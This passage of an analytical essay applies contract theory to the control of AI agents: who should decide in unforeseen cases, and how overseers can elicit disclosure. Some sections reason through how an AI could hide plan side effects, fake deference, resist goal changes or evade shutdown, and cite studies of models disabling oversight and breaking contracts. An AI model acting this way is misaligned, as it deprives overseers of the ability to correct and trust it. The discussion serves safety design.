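Another objection is that the contract is fragile. Hart notes a 2012 paper by Philippe Aghion and four co-authors, which shows that such contracts can fail if there are small doubts about what each side knows. Suppose, in the example, that the buyer and the seller each have a tiny chance of misjudging the value. The seller believes it is 20 and hears the buyer announce 14. If he expects her to be honest, he will conclude that one of them has made a rare mistake and that she really believes it is 14. She would then refuse to buy at 17 and his challenge would fail, so he doesn't challenge her. But this means that a buyer who knows the value is 20 can safely announce 14, and the seller can no longer expect honesty.

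Hart also points out that he knows of nobody who uses these contracts. He doubts that this is because judges would not understand or enforce them, since he thinks some would have learned to in the eighteen years since Maskin and Tirole's paper. His explanation is that people aren't fully rational. When they feel unfairly treated, they resent it and do a worse job than they could, while staying within the terms of the contract. He and Moore call this "shading".

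Hart tested this idea in the laboratory with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder. Students played buyers and sellers of an item worth 20 to the buyer. Supplying it usually cost the seller 10, and occasionally 16. The buyer chose between two contracts. A rigid contract had a fixed price, which competition between sellers kept close to 10, and it led to a sale only when the cost was 10. A flexible contract let the buyer pick a price of up to 16 after both had seen the cost. After a sale, the seller could pay a small amount to impose a large loss on the buyer.

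Fully rational sellers would never do this, so buyers should have preferred the flexible contract, which always allowed a sale. But buyers often chose the rigid contract and earned more from it. Many sellers punished the buyer under the flexible contract when the cost was low, even though buyers typically offered more than 10. Sellers rarely did so under the rigid contract, even though that contract left them almost no profit.

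A calculation based on Hart and Moore's model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the cost is 10 four times in five and 16 otherwise. When it is 10, a seller who receives 10 under the flexible contract feels shortchanged by 6, because the buyer could have paid 16, and makes her lose half that amount. The flexible contract is then worth 0.8 × (20 − 10 − 3) + 0.2 × (20 − 16) = 6.4 to the buyer, while the rigid one is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The right to decide later can therefore cost her more than it brings in, because the seller may resent how she uses it.

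The experiment is only indirect evidence about Maskin and Tirole's contracts, because the students did not play a game with challenges and fines. But it suggests that people may react to a legitimate use of power in ways that the contracts don't allow for. In a later version of the experiment, the flexible contract worked better when buyers could explain in advance how they would set the price.

### When nobody foresaw the payoffs

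Maskin grants that real people may not be able to foresee their payoffs. If they can't, his contract can do harm. Suppose both sides have invested, and the finished product turns out to have a defect that would do 30 units of damage to the buyer's equipment. She honestly announces a value of −30, so the price is −30 + 5 − 12 = −37. The seller has to deliver the harmful product and pay her 37 to take it. He ends up with −46 and she with 5, for a total of −41. If they had abandoned the sale, they would have lost only the 6 they had already invested.

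They could have added a clause cancelling the sale if the value was below the cost. But they had no reason to, because they thought the value would be at least 14. For the same reason, Alice and Rob saw no point in being able to stop a booking. Renegotiating would solve the problem, but parties who had taken Maskin and Tirole's advice would have made it as hard as possible.

A residual control right is more useful here. If the buyer has the right to refuse delivery, she can use it as soon as she learns of the defect, even though nobody anticipated it. If the seller instead has the right to insist on delivery at a fixed price of 13, he gains 8 by delivering and she loses 43, so she can pay him something between 8 and 43 to cancel the sale. Either way, they avoid the damage only if she notices the defect before delivery, which she can't do if it appears only once the product is in use. In the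 second case she also needs enough money to pay him.

So the theory gives a good reason for someone to have the right to decide in cases that nobody listed. But the hold-up argument about who should have that right becomes weaker, because a loss people don't expect can't deter them. Suppose the mine's manager has control, as in the second row of the first table, and the plant hasn't thought of hold-up. The plant expects to keep the full 6, so it installs the boiler, and the manager also invests. The total gain is 3, compared with 2 if the plant had control. The manager then holds the plant up and takes half of the 6, so she ends up with 4 and the plant with −1.

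We might still want to give the plant control to protect it from this loss, but the reason would be fairness, not efficiency. The original argument applies again if the plant suspects that something will go wrong without knowing what, perhaps because this has happened to it before. The plant then needs a rough estimate of how much it could lose, and that is the kind of number that was hard to justify for a column headed "something else".

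Aghion and Bolton's reasoning depends less on what people expected when they invested. If the parties can't compensate each other after a surprise, the outcome depends on the interests of whoever has control. We can sometimes judge in advance whose interests are likely to lead to the worst decisions, even if we can't list those decisions. For example, a founder who loves her job will probably keep a failing company going too long, whatever is making it fail. Shifting control when net worth falls below a certain level guards against this, and nobody has to predict the cause. But it works only if the surprise affects net worth before it is too late to act.

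## Delegating to an agent who knows of options the principal does not

The buyer of the defective product could refuse delivery only if she noticed the defect in time. A right to decide is of little use to someone who doesn't know what there is to decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often have little control over it, and the board may approve whatever the top managers propose. Grigorev had formal authority over his servers, but when he let the destroy command run, Claude Code had real authority, because he was following its proposal and had less information about the situation than it did.

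### Why a principal might prefer not to know

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look alike at first. Some are so bad that neither person would pick a project at random. Both the principal and the agent can work to find out what the projects are worth. If the principal finds out, she chooses her own favourite. If only the agent finds out, he proposes his favourite, and she approves it because she would do worse by guessing.

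Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her, and the agent's favourite is worth 80 to her on average. Let P be the chance that she finds out what the projects are worth, and A the chance that he does. Leaving aside the effort it takes her, she expects

P × 100 + (1 − P) × A × 80.

The agent's work makes a difference only if the principal hasn't found out for herself, so he works less when he expects her to investigate. Suppose he finds out with probability A = 1 − P, where P is the probability that she does. She gets 100 if she finds out, 80 if only he does, and 0 if neither does. If she never investigates, he always finds out, and she gets 80. If she finds out half the time, so does he, and she gets 50 + 20 = 70 on average. Investigating then leaves her worse off despite being better informed, even if it takes no effort. She gains from investigating only if she finds out more than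 three-quarters of the time.

The principal can't believably promise not to check the agent's work, because once he has done it, she would want to check it and switch to the option she prefers. Aghion and Tirole suggest that being overworked makes the promise believable. In their model, a firm does best to give a manager more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, since each of them then shows more initiative. The principal can also give the agent formal authority over some decisions, which makes most sense for those that matter little to her and a lot to him.

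This case for staying uninformed is weaker for AI systems, because an AI agent has no obvious reason to search less thoroughly when its overseer may overrule it. Aghion and Tirole also contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as misbehaviour, such as embezzlement, and closer supervision simply improves behaviour. An overseer with too many agents to supervise still loses control, just as an overworked manager does. In a version of the model where a project loses value with time, the principal also checks less carefully when the decision is urgent, so an agent whose project she would dislike may gain by proposing it late.

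### Choosing which options to mention

Aghion and Tirole's principal knows that the projects exist, even if she doesn't know what they are worth. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) studies a principal who has never heard of some of the options. The agent knows them all and decides which ones to tell her about. She then lists the options he may use. He learns what the task requires only after she has made the list, and then chooses an option from it.

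For example, suppose a company's purchasing manager has to buy a machine for a job whose size is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. He wants a machine that matches the job exactly. The company, which has to pay for it, would prefer one 10 units smaller. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the size he buys and the size that side wants.

If the company knows about every machine, it should let him buy any size up to 80. He will then buy the 80 for every job above 80. The company's ideal machine for those jobs ranges from 70 to 90 and averages 80, so 80 is the right limit.

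Now suppose the company knows about a machine of size 72 but none between 72 and 88. The manager tells it about every machine except those between 72 and 87. If the company permits the 87, he will use it for jobs above 79.5, which are closer to 87 than to 72. The company's ideal size for those jobs averages about 79.8, which is also slightly closer to 87. So it permits the 87, which it would have refused if it had known about the 80.

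The manager has given up some machines just below the old limit in exchange for one well above it. He loses little, because either the 72 or the 87 is nearly right for most of the jobs those machines would have suited. He gains much more on the largest jobs, where the old limit kept him furthest from what he wanted.

Auster and Pavoni prove that, under some technical conditions, the agent gains by hiding options when the principal doesn't know about the highest option she would allow if she knew everything. If she does know about it, and would always rather fill a gap in her list than leave it open, he can't gain by hiding anything. An overseer who knows many options can therefore still be easy to mislead if she doesn't know about the moderate option that would be her limit. In examples like this one, the agent also hides more when his interests are further from the principal's.

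Some evidence of this comes from finance. Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 Italian investors and found that those who knew less reported being offered fewer products and saw those products as more extreme. These are the investors' own reports, so they can't show that advisers were hiding anything.

The manager tells the company about some machines because he may buy only what is on its list. If the company instead listed the machines he may not buy, he would have no reason to mention any, since he could already buy anything not on the list. An overseer who wants an AI agent to tell her about unfamiliar commands should likewise list permitted commands rather than forbidden ones.

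### Letting the agent ask again

A list of permitted options also rules out good ones that the principal hasn't heard of. The company could let the manager come back once he has seen the job and ask for a machine that isn't on the list. Both sides do better in this example if it does:

| | Company's average loss | Manager's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows every machine | 86.7 | 26.7 |
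| The manager hides those between 72 and 87 and can't ask again | 93.2 | 10.1 |
| The manager hides the same machines and can ask again | 90.4 | 7.3 |

Suppose the job needs a 74, and the manager asks for one. The company has never heard of this machine. The nearest ones it knows about are the 72 and the 87, so it thinks he would make the same request for any job between 73 and 80.5. On average over that range, agreeing is better for the company than refusing, so it agrees. If it had known he could have asked for a 75 or a 76 instead, it would have worked out that the job needed exactly 74, and allowed him only the 72.

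The company is therefore too generous with some requests, but it avoids worse outcomes, such as the manager using the 87 for a job that needs an 80. Auster and Pavoni show that, for a given initial disclosure, allowing later requests never hurts a principal who prefers to fill gaps in her list and accepts every request that seems worthwhile to her.

But a manager who can ask again later may disclose less at first. In this example, allowing later requests helps the company only if it already knows about a machine within about 12 units of 80. Suppose the nearest ones it knows about are 15 units away. If the manager can't ask again, he hides a fairly narrow range, and the company's average loss is 95.4. If he can, he hides almost everything between 65 and 95, because he can ask for those machines later, and the average loss rises to 97.9.

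AI agents that can run a list of approved commands but must ask permission for anything else work under a similar arrangement. But Auster and Pavoni assume that the principal fully understands an option as soon as she hears of it. Grigorev had known about "terraform destroy" for years but was unaware of a consequence of using it that night. A model in which people are unaware only of actions can't represent that.

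### When silence tells the listener nothing

We might expect people to protect themselves by being suspicious of anyone who leaves something out. Economists have long argued that such suspicion forces a seller to reveal everything he can prove. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) derives this result for a cautious buyer who never completely rules out any quality level that fits what the seller has shown her.

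Suppose a seller can prove how good his wine is, and the buyer will order more if it is better. The seller of the best wine will prove it. A buyer who sees no proof can then conclude that the wine isn't the best, so the seller of the second-best wine will want to prove its quality too. The same reasoning applies to each lower quality, so the buyer treats any vague claim as a sign of the lowest quality consistent with it.

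Heifetz and colleagues then add an aspect of quality that the buyer hasn't thought of. Suppose it is age, which makes a poor wine worse and a good wine better. From worst to best, the wines are old and poor, young and poor, young and good, and old and good. The buyer thinks of all wine as young. The seller of an old, good wine will tell her its age, because she will then order more. The seller of an old, poor wine will admit that it is poor but not mention its age. If the buyer knew that age mattered, she would take his silence to mean that the wine was old. Since she doesn't, she infers nothing from it and orders as much as she would of a young, poor wine. Heifetz and colleagues cite experiments by Li and Schipper that give this prediction some support.

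The investor made the same kind of mistake when she didn't notice that nobody was discussing overseas sales, but nobody was trying to mislead her. The wine seller stays silent on purpose, knowing the buyer won't be suspicious.

The buyer could make the seller's silence informative again by asking how old the wine is. An overseer can likewise ask about any danger she can name and treat an evasive answer as a warning. If she only suspects that she is missing something, she can ask whether there is anything else she should know. This may help if the agent is honest, but a dishonest agent can mention something trivial, and she cannot tell whether the answer is complete.

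### Paying to think of more

Thinking of more possibilities before making an agreement takes time and effort. In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (2008) studies people who know that they may have missed something and can spend time and effort looking for it. He finds that they may look too hard.

Suppose a buyer orders a standard design that has a 20% chance of being wrong for her. A wrong design is worth 50 less to her, and the seller can correct it later at a cost of 10. They would split the remaining gain of 40, so she would pay him 10 for the work and another 20 as his share. Because he expects to make money from corrections, he gives her a discount of 5 in advance.

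If she discovers a problem before signing, she saves the 30 but loses the discount, a gain of 25. An investigation that was sure to find any problem would therefore be worth 0.2 × 25 = 5 to her, if the seller didn't expect it. But it would save the two of them together only the 10 for the correction, so it is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to them jointly. If it costs 4, she will pay for it, and together they will be worse off.

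A seller who already knows about the problem could spare her the investigation by telling her. He won't, because he expects to collect 20 later, more than the discount he gave her. If correcting the design cost 45, only 5 would be left to split, so he would collect 2.5 and do better to tell her before signing. Tirole finds that, in general, the seller keeps quiet when the problem would be cheap to fix and may speak up when it would be expensive, because he then bears part of the expense.

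*Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2011) considers a buyer who doesn't suspect that she is missing anything. In one example, a woman owns something worth 1,000 and expects it to suffer damage of 100. There is a 1% chance, which hasn't occurred to her, that the damage will be 900 instead. An insurer can offer to cover only the damage of 100 for a premium of 100. She accepts, and the insurer makes an average profit of 1 because it pays out only 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, she loses the full 1,000, because she has paid the premium of 100 and has no cover for the damage of 900.

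Filiz-Ozbay proves that a single insurer always has an equilibrium in which it mentions no dangers that are new to the buyer. A clause excluding anything the policy doesn't mention wouldn't warn her. The policy already covers everything she has thought of, so she thinks the clause excludes nothing.

Competition can help, because a rival insurer may win the buyer's business by mentioning the larger damage and offering to cover it. When several insurers know all the dangers, there is an equilibrium in which each of them mentions every danger and offers full cover at no profit. Filiz-Ozbay doesn't show that this always happens. But if some danger the buyer hasn't thought of is at least as bad for her as what she already expects, the insurers will tell her about something new in every symmetric equilibrium.

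### Rules that make silence expensive

Courts can also change what people have reason to disclose, because they decide what happens when a contract has a gap. They often fill the gap with the terms most people would have wanted. In 1989, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term the better-informed side would dislike, so that this side has to speak up to get a different one. They called such a term a penalty default.

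In the classic example, the English case of Hadley v Baxendale (1854), a mill had stopped because its crankshaft broke, and a carrier was late delivering the broken shaft to be replaced. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect them. A miller with a lot at stake therefore has to tell the carrier if he wants protection, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

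The rule suits cases of unawareness because the carrier doesn't need to have thought of mills or crankshafts, only to know that customers with unusual risks must mention them. Critics point out that a penalty default may still fail to make people disclose their risks. A delay may not happen, so a miller might prefer to risk one and avoid the higher price that an honest warning would bring.

### Stopping until someone has explained what is unusual

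Under a similar default, an AI agent would have to stop unless it had explained the unusual features of its plan. A footnote in Aghion and Tirole's paper contains a simple version. If the principal knows that one possible project would harm her, but not which one, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that his proposal isn't the harmful one. An overseer who hasn't thought of a danger can't ask for proof that it is absent, but she can still ask what is unusual about the plan, and the agent may know.

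An AI that shares the overseer's goals and has no reason to hide anything would tell her about a danger if it realised she hadn't thought of it, as Rob did with the travel club. But it might assume she already knew, or it might know about the danger only in the sense that it could describe it if asked. Having to explain what is unusual could help in both cases.

The rule also takes up the overseer's attention. Suppose she can carefully read ten explanations a day. If the agent sends her a hundred, each has a 10% chance of a careful reading. If it sends only the twenty most unusual, each has a 50% chance, but those twenty might leave out the dangerous feature. If the rule required too many explanations, she would approve most of them without thought, and the agent would have real authority again.

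If neither side has thought of the danger, the agent can't explain it. The rule can still work if a program, rather than the agent, determines what counts as unusual. In Grigorev's case, a program could have compared the resources Terraform was about to delete with the ones it had created that evening, and stopped the command if any were older. This check would have flagged the course platform even if nobody had thought it was in danger.

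Oversight is harder when the AI has something to hide. Suppose the AI gets 10 if its plan goes ahead and 0 if it has to stop. The plan has a side effect that the overseer hasn't thought of. If the AI explains it, there is a 40% chance that she will approve the plan anyway, so honesty is worth 4 on average. If the AI leaves it out, the plan goes ahead unless she notices that something is missing. Honesty is therefore better for the AI only if she has more than a 60% chance of noticing. Without outside help, that chance may be close to zero, because she can't notice a gap in an explanation if she has no idea what should fill it. The AI could even explain several harmless oddities to make its account look complete.

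Hadley's rule has an advantage here, because the court applies it after the harm occurs, when everyone can see what the miller failed to mention. An overseer could also penalize the AI later, for example by giving it less freedom. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone will trace the harm to the omission, the AI must stand to lose more than 60 for honesty to be the better choice, which is six times what it gains from the plan. This won't deter an AI that doesn't care about its future freedom, or one whose plan would put it beyond the overseer's reach.

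The overseer's power to refuse may make such an AI less forthcoming. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent whom the principal can overrule helps her to investigate only if he likes her favourite project well enough. Suppose her favourite is worth 30% as much to him as his own, and he has a 50% chance of identifying his own. He does better if she stays uninformed, because he then has a 50% chance of getting his favourite, whereas an informed principal would choose hers, which gives him only 30% of its value. In the basic model, an agent with formal authority never loses by informing the principal, since she can't overrule him.

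The overseer could instead reward a second AI for every omission it finds in the first AI's plan. The second AI would then have the same reason to speak up as Filiz-Ozbay's rival insurer, and omissions would be more likely to be found before the overseer approves the plan. But competition works in Filiz-Ozbay's model because all the insurers know all the dangers and each gains by exposing what the others hide. A second AI with the same training may have missed the same danger, and one that shares the first AI's aims may notice the danger but prefer not to reveal it.

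## Who should hold residual control over an AI system

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory of incomplete contracts to AI by treating a machine's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, as its contract. Designers leave gaps in rewards for many of the same reasons that people leave gaps in contracts. They overlook some cases and decide that other, unlikely ones aren't worth the engineering effort. They also leave out things they care about but don't know how to train a system on, much as people leave out contract terms that no court could check. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose, planning to improve the reward once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have far too many possible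 outputs for anyone to score each one in advance.

A gap in the reward can put a machine at odds with people even if it only does what its reward encourages. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system weakly strategic. The boat that circled its targets without finishing the race is an example. A strongly strategic system would also protect its reward, for example by manipulating people or evading shutdown. Such behavior was speculative in 2018, but Miehling and colleagues cite later experiments in which models behaved differently when nobody was monitoring them, or disabled oversight that interfered with a goal.

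For weakly strategic systems, one remedy from economics is to "sell the firm to the agent". An owner who keeps all the profit has a reason to care about everything that affects it, including things no contract mentions. A system that labels photographs on a social network could be rewarded for the network's size, its advertising income and a lack of bad publicity. When Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, the error probably hurt the company on all of these measures. This remedy gives the system an owner's incentives but not an owner's right to decide. It can help with an outcome that nobody listed only if the outcome affects one of the broader measures, and that effect may not appear until the harm is done.

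### Filling gaps with implied terms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly propose filling gaps in an AI's reward the way law and custom fill gaps in a contract. In an example they borrow, a robot learns to carry boxes across a room and is rewarded only for that. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot will knock it over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, because her contract has implied terms as well as written ones. She knows that if she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel bad about breaking it.

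No fixed rule can tell a worker carrying boxes whether to avoid breaking a vase in her way. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, she should hurry and let the vase break. If the vase is sacred to those patients, perhaps she shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict how a community would judge an action in its context, and that count likely condemnation as a loss. They don't want designers to build the community's norms into the machine, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract. People can turn to lawyers and courts when the answer is unclear, and machines may need similar institutions.

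Later work develops the comparison with law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes using legal rules as a source of values for AI, legal methods to guide its reasoning, and legal concepts as a blueprint for solving alignment problems. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) draws on implied authority, the doctrine that lets a human agent do what her task requires without express permission. It also says computer scientists have paid too little attention to an agent's loyalty and to third parties.

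Language models are already good at inferring unwritten terms. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term in a real contract, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the contract. Lay readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88% of the time. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual.

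This is weaker evidence about possibilities that nobody considered, because the parties had thought about every term that Arbel and Hoffman hid and may have adjusted the rest of the contract to fit it. Arbel and Hoffman argue that models could also recover many terms that the parties never drafted. This is plausible if similar contracts usually contain such a term, but there is no usual term for a possibility that is new to everyone.

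Implied terms also help a machine only after it has noticed the possibility they apply to. Nobody needed to tell Claude Code that engineers don't want to lose their live databases, but it still proposed the destroy command.

The alternative is to leave the gap open and name someone to decide how to fill it when it matters. Arbel and Hoffman note that businesses sometimes give this job to an arbitrator, a joint committee or a project manager.

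Suppose an AI agent guesses its user's wishes correctly 98% of the time in ordinary cases and 60% of the time in unusual ones. A wrong guess does 50 units of harm. Asking takes 5 units' worth of the user's time and always gets the right answer. Guessing loses 1 unit on average in an ordinary case and 20 in an unusual one, so the agent should ask only in unusual cases. But it may not be able to tell which cases are unusual. If one in ten is unusual, guessing every time loses 2.9 units on average, less than the 5 lost by asking, so the agent would never ask and would get 40% of the unusual cases wrong. Asking every time is better only when a wrong guess does more than about 86 units of harm.

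Implied terms therefore work best where custom is settled and mistakes are minor. A named decider is better where norms conflict, the user's wishes are unusual, or a mistake would be serious, if she understands the question and receives it in time. Neither method helps if nobody notices an outcome until the harm is done, so people then have to rely on general precautions such as Grigorev's independent backups.

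### How an AI differs from a party to a contract

A contract has to give people a reason to serve someone else's goals, because they have their own. Designers choose a machine's goal, so in principle they can correct a faulty reward without bargaining over it. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a conflict of interest can arise once training has begun. People might then have to buy out a strongly strategic system, as they would pay a supplier to release them from a bad contract.

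Suppose such a system expects to score 10 on its original goal if it keeps that goal, but only 4 on it if it accepts a new one. It will resist the change unless its designers make up the difference of 6. It also gains by making itself harder to change, since it can then demand more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest designing the original reward with later changes in mind. It would be even better if people secured the right to make changes before they had a system that could bargain over it.

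Another difference is that an AI system has no investment of its own to protect. Under the hold-up argument, control should go to whoever needs it in order to invest. Developers pay to build AI systems, and businesses and users spend time and money adapting to them. The argument therefore bears on how these groups should divide control among themselves, but it is not a reason to give the AI system any.

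The result that an indispensable person should own the asset doesn't apply to machines either, because it too is about incentives to invest. If people can't replace a machine, they have a reason to make sure they can manage without it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, compare this to a company documenting an employee's duties so that others can take over if she falls ill or becomes uncooperative.

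A machine may also ignore a right that it can evade. A court can enforce a contract against a firm because the firm has money and property to lose, but a machine may have nothing that a court can take. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input could show whether its goals match ours, because a badly aligned system loses more by being corrected. But they note that a system could fake this by asking about matters on which it already agrees with people and acting alone on the rest. An overseer would have to look at what the system asks about, not just how often it asks, and she couldn't tell from its questions what it had left out.

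### How language models write and keep contracts

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models treat agreements by having Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiate catering contracts. One model played a customer who wanted regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup, and another played the caterer, who had to buy the ingredients. Each contract covered eleven weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. In four of the game's six versions, ingredients could change in price, spoil or fail to arrive, and only the caterer knew how likely this was. Each of the nine possible pairings negotiated three times in each version, and 159 of the 162 negotiations ended in agreement.

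None of these contracts included a contingency clause. Such a clause could, for example, have let the caterer replace a missing pizza with other dishes of equal value, or make up a shortfall at the next delivery. On average, a caterer trying to keep the contract would have succeeded 90% of the time. But in one of the two most unpredictable versions, only three of the nine model pairings reached contracts that left both sides better off than no deal.

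The caterers had information about how likely each of these risks was, so they were not unaware of them in the strict sense. The models included contingency clauses when Sajja and colleagues told them to, but the contracts became hardly any more reliable. The game also didn't allow renegotiation, which real businesses could use to repair a gap. Even so, if models omit accidents they know about, the people they negotiate for shouldn't expect the contract to cover accidents nobody has thought of. Those people will need someone with the right to decide what happens when such an accident occurs.

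Sajja and colleagues also tested whether the models would keep 180 prepared contracts. Against an opponent that honoured the contract as long as they did, the models broke it first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest when GPT-5.6-Sol played the customer, typically withholding the final payment once it had all the food. The models broke contracts that were easy to keep about as often as the others. Telling them not to break the contract first, or telling them that the two sides would deal with each other again, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models usually earned less.

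These results suggest that a model's agreement to a contract is not enough to make it comply. An overseer is safer if she controls the agent's passwords and payments, because she can then stop it without relying on its promise to obey. However, the models in this game had instructions to earn as much as they could, and no court could punish them. Their users would also have profited from the breaches, so the results don't show that the models would defy their own users.

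### When people should decide

People can have a good claim to decide even when they know less than the machine. Critch and Krueger describe a doctor who is confident that a patient should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep, but expects him to refuse it. The law requires her to ask him and accept his answer, even if she is right about what is best for him. The off-switch game can't justify that requirement, because the machine in the game defers only when it expects the human's answer to lead to a better outcome.

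People's values may also not yet settle what would be good in a new situation. Suppose an AI system finds a faster way to do a job, but the new method reveals more about its users. Their past choices may not show how much privacy they would give up for the extra speed, and they may have to think about it before they have a view. If the system decided for them, it would be choosing their values as well as acting on them.

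The case for human control is stronger when mistakes are irreversible, but only if people can decide before the system acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking a person after an irreversible action notifies them but gives them no control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that reviewing actions afterwards may not be enough when agents send emails, make payments or change live databases.

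However, people are too slow for some decisions. A self-driving car, for example, can't wait for permission to swerve. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about the danger of people and machines acting together at very different speeds. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency off switches may not work on agents that act much faster than people, and that close oversight can remove much of the benefit of using agents.

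People may also lack the knowledge to use their control well. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off on every decision. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that an overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically prevent.

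Finally, an unnecessary shutdown can do great harm. Critch and Krueger imagine an AI system that runs a city's electrical grid and would shut down on one person's orders. If it obeyed a mistaken order, many people might suffer or die.

Giving one person the right to shut a system down can do more harm than good. Suppose that on one day in 10,000 the system needs to be off, and leaving it on would do 5,000 units of harm. An unnecessary shutdown does 1,000. A lone operator always notices when a shutdown is necessary, but she also orders an unnecessary one on one day in 1,000. On average, her right to shut the system down prevents 0.5 units of harm a day and causes 1, so the city would be better off if she didn't have it.

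Now suppose a second operator has to confirm each shutdown order. She confirms one unnecessary order in 1,000 and rejects one necessary order in ten. If the two operators make their mistakes independently, the right to shut down now prevents 0.45 units of harm a day and causes only 0.001. If both trust the same faulty alarm, the second adds little protection. If only the first has thought of the danger, the second may reject far more than one necessary order in ten.

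Requiring a second person to agree to a stop therefore makes sense when stopping is itself dangerous. When stopping does little harm, as when Claude Code was about to delete some duplicates, one person should be enough.

Critch and Krueger also suggest treating a shutdown as a handoff, in which the machine passes control to someone who can carry on. Switching off the software flying an aircraft is safe only if a pilot is ready to take over. Switching off an automated air traffic control system would be harder, because a group of human controllers would have to coordinate.

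### Dividing decisions between people and machines

Miehling and colleagues propose assigning residual control by the type of decision:

| AI agents decide | People decide |
|---|---|
| Urgent local matters, such as evasive manoeuvres | Long-term strategy |
| Routine matters with clear measures of success and limited risk | New tasks that require value judgements |
| Matters that need heavy computation, or information that only the agent has | Matters with serious or irreversible safety risks |

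An agent that is unsure about a decision could pass it to a person.

Some decisions are urgent but may put lives at risk, such as cutting power to part of a city to prevent a wider blackout. People could decide in advance which districts to protect, and let the system choose when to cut the power.

Decisions that someone puts in the wrong column are harder to deal with. An agent can judge that a decision is routine and low-risk only if it knows what could go wrong. Deleting duplicates looked like a routine job with a clear measure of success, so under this division Claude Code could have decided it alone. The offer to pass on doubtful decisions would have helped only if the agent had doubts. It would be safer to classify actions by what they can do than by what the agent expects them to do. Any command that can delete live data would then go to a person, whatever its purpose.

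Miehling and colleagues also ask how to detect risks that build up over many small decisions. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5%, even though each decision may look safe enough to leave to the agent. A limit on the total risk an agent may take before reporting to a person would help, but it would cover only the risks that somebody had estimated.

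People also need enough time to understand a decision that an agent passes to them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends software that works out which of the agent's planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval, and lets the agent continue with the rest. This makes waiting less expensive, so businesses have less reason to cut back on oversight. But the software may let a harmful action through if nobody has noticed its connection to the one awaiting approval.

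### Which people should have control

An AI agent's developer, its user and any separate business that deploys it may disagree about what it should do. Developers settle some of these conflicts in the rules they publish for their models, which the next section discusses.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) is about a conflict over agents that work inside a user's account on somebody else's platform. A user may want an agent to shop for her or answer her messages, while the platform wants to keep agents out. Examples include Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over AI-assisted shopping and WeChat's dispute with Doubao over agents in messaging accounts.

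Their model is about incentives to invest, and the parties are the user, the company that provides the agent, and the platform. The AI itself is not a party. The user invests in setting up and monitoring the agent's work, the provider in making the agent reliable and compliant with the rules, and the platform in security and infrastructure. They then bargain over the gains. Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements:

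- Under platform control, the platform can block any agent. The user and the provider invest less because they fear hold-up.
- Under user control, the user can let an agent in without the platform's consent. This reduces the fear of hold-up, but the provider doesn't bear all the harm its agent may do to the platform and to other people.
- Under certified delegation, the platform must accept an agent that meets a public standard for matters such as security, record-keeping and the user's authorisation. It can refuse any other agent.

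They calculate the results for one set of illustrative numbers and compare them with an ideal, in which each party invests as much as would be best for all three together:

| | Provider's investment | Total welfare | Shortfall from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |
| Ideal | 1.89 | 10.90 | – |

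User control makes little difference because the user and the provider can't achieve much without the platform's cooperation, and each gains only a sixth of what they could achieve without it in the bargaining. Certification makes more difference because the provider has to invest 1.96 to qualify, which it might not find worthwhile without help such as a subsidy or lower fees. Certified delegation does better than both alternatives only if the standard sets the permitted risk between 0.022 and 0.047, about 17% of the range that Zhang and Xu tested.

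Zhang and Xu stress that these numbers are not estimates of any real dispute. Some also don't follow from the model's formulas. For example, the ideal investments should produce an output of about 16.8, but the published figure is 12.39. Recalculating total welfare from the published investments gives 8.6, 8.8, 9.6 and 10.8, so certified delegation still produces more welfare than the other two arrangements.

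Very little of certified delegation's advantage over user control comes from safety. By the model's formula, expected harm is about 0.05 under user control and 0.03 under certified delegation, while total welfare differs by almost 0.9. Nearly all the gain comes from a more capable agent, because the model treats capability and compliance as a single investment. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that they can't separate the two. If compliance made the agent safer but no more useful, certification would achieve far less with these numbers.

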